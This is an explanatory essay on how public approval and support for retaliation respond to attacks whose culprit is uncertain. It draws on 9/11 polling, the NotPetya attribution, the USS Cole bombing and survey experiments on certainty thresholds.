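# Attribution ambiguity and the public response to attacks with no confirmed culprit

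## Rally effects and what it means to identify an attacker

Public support for a government or leader tends to rise briefly during an international crisis or after an attack on the country. Political scientists call this the rally effect, from the phrase "rally round the flag." Most of the classic research is American because Gallup has been asking Americans since the late 1930s whether they approve of their president, which lets researchers see how wars and bombings affected approval.

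In the best-known cases of rally effects, everyone knew who the enemy was. After other attacks, nobody claims responsibility or the suspect denies it, and attribution (the judgement of who carried out the attack) takes months or never becomes firm. This raises the question of whether a public can unite against an attacker it cannot name.

In a poll that Time reported soon after the September 2001 attacks on New York and Washington, 62% of Americans wanted Congress to declare war at once, and 61% were not sure against whom. At least 23% must therefore have wanted war without being sure whom to fight. But 78% thought it very likely that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was personally involved in the attacks, and 34% thought the same of Saddam Hussein, then the ruler of Iraq. So the 61% probably had more doubt about which country to fight than about who had carried out the attacks.

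### Mueller's three conditions

John Mueller's *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) measured the rally effect statistically. Mueller tried to explain some 300 Gallup readings from 1945 to January 1969 using four factors: how long the president had held office, the state of the economy, war, and major international events. He used multiple regression, which estimates the separate weight of several causes at once.

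Mueller needed a rule for which international events to count, because choosing them by their jumps in popularity would make the argument circular. Under his rule, an event must be international, involve the country directly (and, in his American setting, the president), and be specific and sudden, so that it focuses public attention. Van de Nes (2023), in *The 2007 Cyberattacks in Estonia*, a Leiden University thesis, used the same conditions to study an attack that involved no soldiers.

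None of the conditions requires an attacker, let alone a known culprit. Mueller thought the rally effect partly explained why John F. Kennedy's popularity peaked after the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba that Kennedy's own government had backed.

The polling record supports his point. *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore, 2001) lists the 16 occasions between 1941 and 2001 on which a president's approval rose by ten points or more. Moore attributes seven of them to hopes of peace, including the rises after Lyndon Johnson halted the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968 (14 points) and after the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973 (16 points). Three followed American military action, and two came during Bill Clinton's scandal and impeachment. Only four were responses to an attack or threat against the United States.

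That shows that approval can surge when the public has no enemy to blame, but it does not show that this happens after an attack. Moore left out every event that moved approval by less than ten points, so his list omits attacks that produced little or no rally. In all four attack-or-threat cases, the public had somebody to blame: Japan, the Soviet Union, the Iranian hostage-takers and, by the time Gallup asked about approval, bin Laden.

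The first condition also requires some attribution. To know that an event is international, people must know, or at least believe, that it came from outside. If they cannot tell foreign sabotage from a home-grown plot or an accident, they do not know whether they are in an international crisis. Finding that an event came from abroad is much weaker than naming the attacker, but a government can often do it sooner.

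### Why approval rises, and where a name comes in

*The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (Baum 2002) describes two classic explanations for the rise. Mueller and others attribute it to patriotic feeling, with people supporting the president as the symbol of the country when he turns its attention abroad. Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro attribute it to a lack of criticism. Early in a crisis, the administration holds most of the information, opposition leaders hold back, and journalists have few critical voices to report. The public hears almost nothing against the president, so its approval of him rises.

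Patriotic feeling can start even when no attacker has been identified. Van de Nes, drawing on psychological research, breaks it into fear that sends people to their government for protection, narrowed attention that pushes aside old complaints about the government, and anger at the attacker. A danger is enough to cause the fear and narrowed attention. Identifying the attacker should matter for the anger, since people want their government to act against somebody.

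Gallup's *Americans Clearly Support a Military Response to Terrorist Assault* offers a rough check on this. It reviews four polls taken on the evening of 11 September, before the FBI announced its progress on suspects. In the Ipsos-Reid poll, the reactions Americans felt most strongly were sorrow for the victims (82%), anger (42%), a desire for retribution (34%) and fear of future attacks (31%). Many Americans were therefore angry before officials had named a culprit, though far more reported sorrow. Nobody asked the same question a week later, so we can't tell whether naming a culprit would have raised the 42%.

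Opposition leaders' initial silence depends even less on knowing who the attacker is. While nobody knows who did it, the government has proposed nothing specific, so critics have little to oppose. Identification matters later, when a president wants to strike someone and the opposition can dispute the target. If weeks pass with no culprit, the opposition can also criticize the failure to find one, which is safe because no patriot objects to catching the attacker. On this account, the rally after an unattributed attack should last as long as the opposition withholds criticism, whereas on the patriotic account it should last as long as people feel threatened from outside, whatever the opposition is doing.

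Uncertainty about the attacker may even strengthen the government's position in the short run. Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that citizens who cannot judge a cyberattack for themselves rely on the few accounts that political leaders offer, and blame a familiar enemy. He expects this to turn into conspiratorial thinking over time. If he is right, the public usually soon settles on a culprit, even when none has been confirmed.

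Baum examined the major American uses of force between 1953 and 1998 and expected most new approval to come from the opposition party and independents, because the president's own supporters already approve of him. A popular leader therefore has few people left to win over, so in any comparison of attacks, a small rally does not necessarily mean that the public was unenthusiastic.

### Approval, retaliation and unity

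People who write about rallies often conflate three outcomes that can change independently: approval of the government or leader (the rally effect proper), public support for retaliation against the suspected attacker, and unity across parties and allies.

Most experiments on attribution measure support for retaliation. Researchers describe an invented attack, vary how sure the government is of the culprit, and ask which response people would back. The results are not findings about rallies, since someone can approve of the president precisely because he is waiting to retaliate until he knows who was responsible.

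Americans in September 2001 seem to have felt much like that. On the night of the attacks, Gallup found 92% in favour of military strikes. But 71% wanted to wait until the government had identified those responsible, even if that took months, and only 21% wanted to strike all known terrorist organisations at once. In a second poll the following weekend, reported in Gallup's *Retaliation*, 62% chose to wait and 23% to strike immediately. Gallup measured presidential approval at 86% that same weekend.

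The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. The Pew Research Center (2001) found 82% in favour of military action, including ground troops, against "whoever is responsible" for the attacks. That only commits respondents to punishing the guilty party once it is found, which is easy to support. Newsweek instead asked on 13 and 14 September whether to attack suspected terrorists "even if we're not sure they're responsible", and 54% said yes. That is a big drop from about 90%, but it is still a majority and more than twice the share that chose immediate strikes when Gallup offered waiting as an alternative. CBS found 66% in favour of strikes against the guilty even if innocent people were killed. The polls differ too much for a strict ranking, but doubt about the culprit seems to reduce support at least as much as the prospect of innocent deaths.

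Politicians were able to unite after 9/11 without naming an attacker. Congress passed a force authorisation on 14 September, three days after the attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*. The U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) did not name an enemy. It in effect delegated attribution to the president, letting him use force against the "nations, organizations, or persons he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, along with anyone who harboured them.

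The allies were more careful. In NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001), issued on 12 September, they agreed to invoke Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, if it turned out that someone had directed the attack from abroad. This is the same as Mueller's first condition. They dropped this condition on 2 October, after an American official had briefed them on the investigation and, as NATO (2001) announced, satisfied them that the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda. The target's own legislature had acted within three days without naming an attacker, while friendly third parties pledged help within one day but took three weeks to make the pledge unconditional.

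### Five situations

"Unknown attacker" covers several quite different states of knowledge, and it matters which one the public is in:

- Claimed: Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with its own forces in December 1941 and declared war the same day.
- Unclaimed, with one obvious suspect: Estonians accused Russia of the cyberattacks of 2007, for which a court convicted a single Estonian citizen.
- Unclaimed, with several suspects: hackers "of an unknown origin", as van de Nes puts it, struck the European Union in 2021, and more than one state or gang could have done it.
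- Wrongly attributed: many Americans came to connect Saddam Hussein with al-Qaeda and its attacks, a belief to which Gershkoff and Kushner trace much of the public support for the Iraq war.
- Not recognised as an attack: saboteurs cause a blackout, say, and the grid's operators put it down to a faulty switch.

An attack that the public does not recognise as an attack cannot produce a rally, though if it causes a blackout it may well produce anger at the government for failing to prevent it. The public responds to what it believes, so a firmly believed attribution has the same effect on opinion whether or not it is correct. In 1964, American leaders even won backing for reprisals over a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that almost certainly never took place.

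The two unclaimed situations are harder to reason about. If there is one obvious suspect, most people may treat the case as solved, so the lack of a claim or confession would change little. If there are several suspects, each party can more easily blame the one it prefers. If one of the suspects is domestic, the event may not count as international.

An attack with only a suspected culprit can also become one for which much of the public considers the culprit identified. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *9/11 Attacks*, the New York Times reported on 12 September 2001 that nobody had immediately claimed responsibility and that many officials and experts were pointing to bin Laden. In a Gallup poll on 14 and 15 September, 83% of Americans said bin Laden deserved a great deal of the blame, and for them the question of who was responsible was settled.

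The question of who carried out the September 11 attacks was not settled everywhere. Gallup's *Blame for Sept. 11 Attacks Unclear for Many in Islamic World* reports on a survey of nine countries. Strong majorities in eight of them condemned the attacks, but a majority did not believe that groups of Arabs had carried them out in any country where Gallup asked. People who condemn the same attack but disagree about who committed it seem unlikely to support the same retaliation.

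### The rally of 2001 as a yardstick

Judging whether the public response to an unattributed attack is weak requires a strong response for comparison. The best-measured one is the rally for George W. Bush after the September 11 attacks. Gallup measured his approval at 51% on 7 to 10 September 2001, 86% on 14 and 15 September, and 90% a week later, after he had addressed Congress. The first increase, of 35 points, is the largest Gallup has recorded.

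The rally in Bush's approval also lasted. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), he stayed within five points of his high for 16 weeks and did not fall below 85% until January 2002. From the peak he lost about six points every three months, which brought him to 66% in late September 2002, still 15 points above his rating before the rally.

As a standard for other attacks this is far too demanding. Moore's figures for the four rallies that followed an attack or threat give a better sense of the range:

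| Event | Approval before | Approval after | Rise | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 72% | 84% | 12 points | 30 weeks |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 61% | 74% | 13 points | 31 weeks |
| Hostages seized in Iran, 1979 | 38% | 51% | 13 points | 16 weeks |
| September 11, 2001 | 51% | 86% | 35 points | More than a year |

Moore warns that the durations from the 1940s to the 1960s are uncertain because Gallup polled less often then. But a rise in approval of 12 or 13 points, lasting four to seven months, seems typical for a leader whose country faces a known enemy. A ten-point rise after an unattributed attack would be close enough to that to count as a rally.

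Baum's argument about available converts explains some, but not all, of the gap between the Pearl Harbor and 2001 rallies. Roosevelt had 28 points of approval left to gain and gained 12, or 43%. Bush had 49 left and gained 35, or 71%. Both presidents ended up with nearly the same approval rating.

The 35-point rise in approval is a flawed yardstick for the effect of naming an attacker, because it is not known how much of the rise came before newspapers named bin Laden. The earliest approval poll that Baum cites, by ABC News and the Washington Post, dates from 13 September, a day after newspapers began printing his name. The closest evidence is a question Gallup asked on the night of the attacks, before Bush had spoken to the nation. With no official culprit, 78% were confident in his ability to handle the situation (45% very confident and 33% somewhat confident). But the question measured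 confidence rather than approval, and Gallup had no reading from the week before for comparison.

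## How a culprit is named, how long it takes and who believes it

Naming the author of an unclaimed attack usually takes five steps:

1. People recognise the event as an attack.
2. Investigators gather evidence about who did it.
3. Officials reach a judgement.
4. The government decides whether to publish that judgement.
5. The public believes it or doesn't.

The process can stall at any step, and outsiders can't always tell which one. A government that says nothing may have no suspect, or it may have a strong case that it doesn't want to reveal. Not everyone waits for officials to finish. Newspapers were printing bin Laden's name within a day of the September 2001 attacks.

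NotPetya, a malicious program, spread around the world in June 2017. The attackers disguised what they were doing, but two governments later accused a third by name.

### Recognising the attack

A bomb leaves little doubt that somebody has attacked, but Schulzke points out that citizens sometimes can't tell whether a cyberattack has taken place at all, and intruders can leave hidden code in a power grid for a long time before they use it.

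NotPetya's damage was obvious at once, but the attack looked like ordinary crime. Reports of malware in Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors began to surface on 27 June, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents*. The program disrupted Ukrainian banks, power, airports and metro services and reached 64 other countries. IBTimes UK explains that it was disguised as ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can charge to restore them. The ransom was about $300 in bitcoin.

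The disguise had flaws. Silicon Republic's *UK lays the blame for NotPetya cyberattack at Russia's door* reports that the attackers had no working system for handling payments and that victims who paid never recovered their files. A gang that wanted money was unlikely to operate this way, since victims stop paying once they hear that paying doesn't work. The location of the damage was also suspicious, as the security company ESET put 80% of it in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

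NotPetya also hit Russian businesses, which seemed to point away from Russia. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* attributes this to an indiscriminate design that let the malware spread beyond its Ukrainian targets. That explanation is plausible, but the Russian victims gave anyone who wanted to doubt Russia's guilt an argument.

Mueller's first condition for a rally is that the event be international, but NotPetya looked like criminal extortion, which is a matter for the police even when it crosses borders. People in Britain or the United States whose employer lost its files that week had little reason to think that a foreign government had attacked anyone, let alone their own country. Even once they learned of Russia's role, they were bystanders to an attack on Ukraine, so NotPetya is a poor test of whether late attribution prevents a rally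 in the target country.

### Gathering evidence and reaching a judgement

Investigators of a cyberattack have to connect the computers involved to the people who used them, and then those people to a government. The second connection is often harder. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the Virtual to the Real*, note that a state is responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its control, but that investigators can rarely establish this from the malware alone. They add that the states most able to carry out a large attack also tend to be the best at hiding it. Some attackers also plant evidence against somebody else.

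In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) treat attribution as partly an art, in which investigators reduce their uncertainty by degrees and the political stakes affect how certain they need to be. They object to the common view of attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't.

Officials usually end up with a probability that a suspect was responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's statement on a later attack, *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks*, defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95% or more.

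Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reports that ministers judged the Russian government responsible because the assessment's "almost certainly" was the highest level available, and because of the broader context. A few hours later the White House announced, without any qualification, that the Russian military had launched the attack, so most Americans heard the accusation without the probability. At the bottom of the NCSC's range for "almost certainly", one such accusation in twenty would be wrong. That error rate is probably acceptable for a diplomatic protest, but much less so for a war.

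### The USS Cole

Officials sometimes have an obvious suspect but too little evidence to act. In October 2000, suicide bombers steered a boat full of explosives into the American destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden, Yemen, killing 17 sailors. Nobody claimed the attack at the time. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024), which mistakenly gives the toll as 19, says the American government suspected al-Qaeda, which had vowed to drive American forces out of Muslim lands. By its account, Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush decided against retaliation because they lacked the evidence to "nail down responsibility with certainty".

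Both presidents had a very high certainty threshold, which is the lowest probability of guilt at which a person supports a given response. Yet Bush went to war against the same organisation less than a year after the Cole bombing and within a month of the September 11 attacks. The evidence was better by then, but far more people had also died, and both could have made him more willing to strike.

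The USS Cole bombing is good evidence that doubt about the culprit can keep a government from retaliating. It is weaker evidence about the public, because leaders decided whether to strike. A president with other reasons to avoid a strike can also find the lack of proof convenient.

The Republic of Agora (2025) reported a similar pattern in cyberattack wargames. In one scenario, a private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, while another firm blamed hacktivists (hackers with a political cause). Players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was behind an attack. Although the crises were invented and no lives were at stake, the players, like Clinton and Bush, did not know enough to justify a quick response.

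### 233 days to an accusation

Britain accused Russia of NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the White House followed within hours. The attribution delay for the British and American publics was 233 days from the first reports. Ukraine's security service had blamed Russia within a week of the attack.

American officials did not regard this as slow. On a press call a month later, one praised "our pattern of quick and accurate attribution", according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Background Briefing by Senior National Security Officials on Treasury Sanctions* (2018). An FBI official on the same call said it takes time to become confident enough "to publicly report or impose costs".

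However, 233 days, or about 33 weeks, is longer than any of the four rallies in Moore's table except the one of 2001. The accusation therefore came too late to add much to a rally. If people can rally without an official culprit, a typical rally would have ended before Britain or the United States named Russia. If they can't, the rally would have had to start almost eight months after the damage, when most victims had long since replaced their computers.

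Official estimates of the damage differed widely:

- Britain put the cost to organisations across Europe at hundreds of millions of pounds.
- Australia, in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*, put the cost to major international businesses at hundreds of millions of dollars.
- The White House spoke in February of billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas.
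- An official on the March press call said "$10 billion and more" worldwide.

The governments were counting different things, which explains part of the gap. But the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, as Axios reports, so the Australian figure looks low for all the large firms together. The $10 billion figure is the highest of the four. The official mentioned it in passing while arguing that responsible countries do not release malware that spreads without limits, so it is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

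The first American penalties for NotPetya were modest, although the White House had called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. In February the White House promised "international consequences", and when reporters asked what they would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). On 15 March the Treasury announced sanctions on five organisations and 19 people, most of them for interfering in the 2016 election. For NotPetya, it sanctioned the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and six people connected with it. The GRU was already under American sanctions through an executive order, and only two of the six people were newly sanctioned.

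NotPetya doesn't show whether the long delay caused the small response, because other factors could also explain it. The damage fell mainly on Ukraine, nobody had reported deaths, and Russia has nuclear weapons. No well-known poll shows whether the British or American public believed the accusation or wanted a harsher response. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the accusation as part of a "Russophobic campaign", and it is unclear how many people outside Russia agreed with him.

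### Deciding whether to publish

A government that has decided who carried out an attack has some good reasons to announce it. It can warn the attacker, help other victims defend themselves and prepare the public for a response. In the United States it may also gain legal authority. Congress has authorised the executive to respond to attacks from particular countries and groups, and Eichensehr observes that an administration which attributes an attack to one of these can act with Congress's authority instead of relying on the president's constitutional powers alone. That gives the executive a small extra incentive to blame a country or group Congress has already named.

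It also has good reasons to keep quiet. The best studied is that revealing evidence that another state has broken international rules would expose the sources and methods used to collect it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes this problem in nuclear intelligence. If the evidence comes from a tapped telephone, the other side changes its telephones, and if it comes from an informant, the other side may imprison or kill them.

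In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson define the dilemma more exactly. It requires two things at once:

- Incrimination benefits, the political gains from showing that somebody else is guilty (or that oneself or a friend is innocent).
- Adaptation costs, the harm that follows when others change their behaviour because of what they have learned.

A government with little to gain from an accusation just keeps its evidence secret. If the culprit already knows about the wiretap that produced the evidence, or would find it too hard to change its methods, the government loses little by publishing. The choice is hard when the proof would persuade people but publishing it would destroy a source that investigators will need again.

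Carnegie and Carson use the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The Kennedy administration published intelligence showing Soviet missiles in Cuba, which undermined Soviet credibility and, they write, had an enormous effect on Kennedy's support at home. In March 1963 the CIA director complained in a memorandum that these disclosures had made it harder for America to collect intelligence. According to another memorandum, the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

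Kennedy could nevertheless choose which secret to give up. As War on the Rocks recounts, his ambassador showed the photographs from U-2 spy planes at the United Nations, while the United States and Britain concealed that they were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The photographs were enough, because most people can understand a picture of a missile site once someone has explained it. Evidence about a cyberattack is rarely so easy to understand. A page of computer code means nothing to most voters, and the most convincing proof, such as an intercepted conversation between the attackers, may also do the most harm if revealed.

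Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international organisation that can examine it in confidence. Something similar happened in 2001, when an American official briefed NATO on the investigation and the allies then made their pledge of help unconditional. This is a good way to persuade governments, but it is much less effective with the public, who have to trust that someone else has seen the proof.

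The hacking of the Democratic National Committee in 2016 shows the weakness of this arrangement. The American government blamed Russia in October. On 29 December the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a technical report with samples of malware, but it contained little forensic evidence to confirm the accusation, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. Barack Obama, President-elect Donald Trump and members of Congress learned more in classified briefings the following January. The public had only the published evidence, and by then had also heard Trump suggest that Russia's role was unclear.

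*Attributing the Russian Cyberattack*, an article in The Cipher Brief, expresses no doubt that Moscow was guilty but argues that such weak public cases give state hackers their plausible deniability. On that view, accusers create some of the doubt that protects attackers. An attacker can keep its deniability even when intelligence agencies know who it is, provided it makes sure that they would lose too much by explaining how they know.

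Private security companies can avoid part of the problem because they usually have no spies or wiretaps to protect. Eichensehr finds in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that their attributions are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and that they sometimes name states that governments have chosen not to name. But companies can't impose sanctions, and they don't always have a reason to publish what they find.

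Victims have even less reason to name a culprit publicly. Brett Callow, who advises companies after cyberattacks, told a 2026 security conference that public attribution is "extremely risky" because those accused may respond (Channel Dive, 2026). A government might retaliate diplomatically, and criminals might publish the data they stole. The organisation that first notices an attack may therefore prefer that nobody learn who did it.

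Accusing a foreign power can also make a government's own citizens distrust it. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, deterrence and the politics of attribution*, study foreign disinformation, which mixes with a country's own political debate. A government that attributes a message to a foreign power is also judging an argument its citizens are having, and some of them will suspect its motives. That risk seems smaller after a bombing or a blackout, which few citizens will defend, but it would grow if the accusation helped one party.

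### Whom the public believes

A report by RAND, an American research institute, for Microsoft lists what makes an attribution credible: strong evidence, the skill to interpret it, a good track record, a reputation for objectivity, and a transparent method with independent review. An intelligence agency can have the first three but lack the last, because it can't be transparent without revealing its sources. So the public often has little chance to check the accusation and has to decide whether to trust the accuser. Two sets of survey experiments test how Americans make that decision.

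Kreps and Das published theirs a week before NotPetya struck. They recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and described to each an invented cyberattack on the United States in which intelligence officials said Russia was involved. They varied four details independently:

- The target was either the banks, with customers losing their savings, or nuclear power plants, with people dying of radiation sickness.
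- The attack had either hundreds or thousands of victims.
- Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" involved.
- The assessment either had or did not have bipartisan support.

They then asked each person about one of four responses: gathering more information first, economic sanctions, a similar cyberattack on Russia, or air strikes.

Bipartisan support for the assessment raised backing for sanctions, a cyberattack and air strikes by about six points each. Support for air strikes was about 32 points higher when the attack had killed Americans, a very large difference given that only about a third of respondents supported them overall. Deaths did not increase support for sanctions or a cyberattack. The number of victims had little effect. A higher number raised support for air strikes by almost four points, but the increase just missed statistical significance.

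The stated certainty of the attribution had no appreciable effect. This surprised Kreps and Das, who had expected people to be reluctant to act on uncertain evidence. They suggest that respondents may not have distinguished between the two phrases, or that the information about the parties outweighed the difference. Both conditions name a single suspect whom intelligence officials consider likely to be guilty, so the result is little evidence of how people respond when there is no suspect or when the odds are closer to even. It does suggest that much of the public doesn't notice the care the NCSC takes over "almost certainly".

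The six-point difference calls for some caution too. It compares an assessment that both parties accept with one that respondents are told the parties dispute, but in a real crisis people may hear nothing from the opposition for days. The participants were also not a representative sample of Americans. Still, the result fits Brody and Shapiro's account of rallies, in which support depends on whether opposition leaders criticise the government. Kreps and Das asked about retaliation instead of approval, and agreement between the parties increased support for that as well.

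Leal and Musgrave's *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022) examined whether Democrats and Republicans really disagree about who is guilty. In its survey, they were far apart on how much of a threat Russia posed in cyberspace. But in the first of two experiments, both parties responded similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution. They differed when the question connected the attribution to punishment. Democrats then seemed to answer strategically, to avoid endorsing a proposal by then-President Donald Trump.

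Leal and Musgrave call this cheerleading, because people were supporting their side more than reporting a belief. If they are right, polls after a disputed attribution exaggerate how many people doubt it. That only partly helps a government that wants to retaliate, because citizens who privately believe the accusation but won't support the president's response are no more use to him than citizens who don't believe it. Baum's argument implies that they are also the people he most needs to win over.

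The second experiment compared endorsements from the intelligence agencies with endorsements from independent experts. Supporters of both parties responded much more favourably to the independent experts. This is a problem for governments, because the agencies hold most of the secret evidence. A government could let a private company make the accusation first and then confirm it, but that would work only as long as the companies agree. If two firms openly disagree, as in the 2025 wargame, each side can cite an independent expert.

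These results complicate Schulzke's argument that uncertainty lets political leaders frame an attack and direct blame towards a familiar enemy. He is probably right about the period he mainly discusses, immediately after an attack, when there are few competing accounts. Kreps and Das made a similar assumption when designing their experiment. They named Russia as the culprit because they expected respondents to think of it anyway if the country was invented. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, likewise find that people who are unsure about the evidence rely on their existing opinion of the suspect.

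But leaders soon share the power to tell the public whom to blame. Security companies often publish before governments do, and Leal and Musgrave's respondents preferred independent experts when they had them. The six-point effect of bipartisan agreement is also modest if the public depends on its leaders to assign blame.

Blaming a familiar enemy is sometimes correct. Ukrainians who suspected Russia of NotPetya in its first week relied more on experience than on forensic evidence, and the British and American governments later reached the same conclusion. Schulzke worries more about accountability. If the government keeps its proof secret, voters can't punish it for accusing the wrong country, and they can't tell whether a silent government is being careful or protecting somebody.

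## How doubt about the culprit lowers support for retaliation

Even people who trust the investigators have to decide how certain they must be before supporting retaliation. Two American presidents wanted near-certainty before retaliating for the USS Cole bombing, while a small majority in one September 2001 poll was ready to attack suspected terrorists without it. Reasonable people can set such different standards, as a short calculation shows.

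### The certainty threshold

Suppose a citizen thinks the suspect is guilty with probability p. Punishing a guilty suspect has a benefit, B, which might come from ending an attack that is still under way, discouraging the next one or satisfying a desire for revenge. Striking an innocent suspect has a cost, C, which might include a new enemy and the deaths of people who had nothing to do with the attack. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of retaliation is:

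p × B − (1 − p) × C

Retaliation pays only if this is above zero, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the citizen's certainty threshold. It depends only on the ratio of C to B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Suspect | B | C | Certainty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ally nor rival | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Ally | 2 | 18 | 0.90 |
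| Rival | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

The benefit is the same in every row. A mistaken strike on an ally does more harm because it also ruins a friendly relationship, while some people would see little harm in hitting a rival that was innocent this time. If investigators put the probability of guilt at 80%, this citizen would back retaliation against the rival or the neutral country but not against the ally.

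A worse attack should lower the threshold, because punishing it is worth more. If B rises from 2 to 6 for the neutral country, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

Support also depends on the number of suspects. If the attacker must be one of two neutral countries and both are equally likely, each is guilty with probability 0.50. With B back at 2, the citizen supports striking neither, despite being certain that one of them is guilty.

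Citizens disagree about B and C, so they have different thresholds. Support for retaliation across the population should therefore rise gradually as certainty increases.

### Certainty compared with damage

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, tested how much doubt about the culprit matters compared with the weapon and the damage. Their survey experiment varied an attack's means (cyber or physical), its effects, and the certainty and timing of attribution. They argued that the last two, which they called covertness, matter most. One existing theory holds instead that the means determine the response, so cyberattacks should lead to escalation less often than physical attacks. Another holds that the material damage determines it.

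Covertness had the largest effect on support for retaliation, and the scale of the damage had no detectable effect. Support was generally high whether the damage was large or small, so the effect of covertness doesn't imply that most people opposed retaliation after a covert attack.

The formula above leaves out timing, but B could shrink as the months pass. Punishment that comes eight months after an attack, as it did after NotPetya, probably does less to stop the attacker and satisfies fewer people. If B falls from 2 to 1 while C stays at 6, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. Investigators usually find more evidence over time, so a government that waits may become more certain, but its citizens may also demand more certainty than they did at first.

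The result on damage is harder to accept because the formula predicts that people need less certainty after a worse attack, and two other experiments found that harm matters. In Kreps and Das's experiment, deaths made air strikes much more popular. Leal and Musgrave found that people chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased, according to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*. Deaths led to the most drastic choices, and billions of dollars of economic damage had about the same effect as several deaths.

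These experiments may have measured different things. If most people want some retaliation after any attack, extra damage can't add many supporters, but it can make the existing supporters want harsher retaliation.

### How certain Americans want to be

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler tried to find out how certain people need to be about the culprit before they support retaliation. They surveyed 2,025 Americans using a discrete-choice design, in which people choose between bundles of details and researchers infer from the choices how much each detail matters.

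Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* describes a typical question, in which respondents compared two scenarios and said which course they preferred. Intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that the United Kingdom had done so in the other. Each scenario also included a means of retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate.

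Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the culprit fell. The researchers put the overall threshold for public support at about 60% certainty, though it varied by suspect. In the formula, a 60% threshold means that the harm of hitting an innocent country is 1.5 times as large as the benefit of punishing a guilty one.

Sixty percent certainty is a fairly permissive standard. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%. But the study covered economic, diplomatic and military responses, and a mistake does much less harm with some of these than with others, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that most Americans would support bombing a country at 60% certainty.

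At 50% certainty, respondents leaned more towards retaliation if the suspect was China than if it was Britain, which is the kind of difference the table predicts. People may think that hitting Britain by mistake would be a disaster (a high C). Or they may not believe that Britain would attack the United States, whatever the intelligence agencies report, in which case their own p is well below 50%.

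The study also found that uncertainty had a stronger effect on support when the suspect was an ally, which helps to separate these explanations. The formula predicts this if C is high, because each ten-point drop in certainty lowers the expected value of retaliation by a tenth of B + C, which is 2 for the ally in the table and 0.4 for the rival. If people instead disbelieved accusations against allies and halved whatever probability they heard, a ten-point drop would count as only five and should affect their support less.

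So fear of a harmful mistake probably explains at least part of the difference. Jardine, Porter and Shandler put more emphasis on what people already believe about the suspect. The distinction matters in practice because evidence can change people's beliefs about who is guilty, but attacking an ally by mistake would still be just as harmful.

Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. The same 50% assessment could therefore divide the parties differently depending on the suspected country, even if both accepted the intelligence.

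Differences in design may explain why Kreps and Das's respondents seemed indifferent to how certain officials were, while Jardine, Porter and Shandler's did not. The suspect in Kreps and Das's experiment was Russia, a rival, so many respondents may have thought "probably" was certain enough. Jardine, Porter and Shandler expressed certainty in numbers, went as low as 40% and let people compare two scenarios, all of which make a difference in certainty easier to notice.

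### Doubt and milder responses

Doubt should also affect which kind of retaliation people want, since a government can lift a mistaken sanction but can't undo a mistaken air strike. Suppose sanctions have a B of 1 and a C of 1, while air strikes have a B of 3 and a C of 12. A citizen with these values would do nothing below 50% certainty, choose sanctions between 50% and about 85%, and choose air strikes above that. Between 80% and about 85%, air strikes are better than doing nothing, but sanctions are better still.

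In *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter (2020) report a discrete-choice experiment in which doubt about the culprit reduced support for the more severe forms of retaliation. They concluded that the attribution problem makes attacks harder to deter but also helps keep conflicts from escalating. On this evidence, most people may still support a response to an unattributed attack, but a weaker one than they would support if the culprit were proven.

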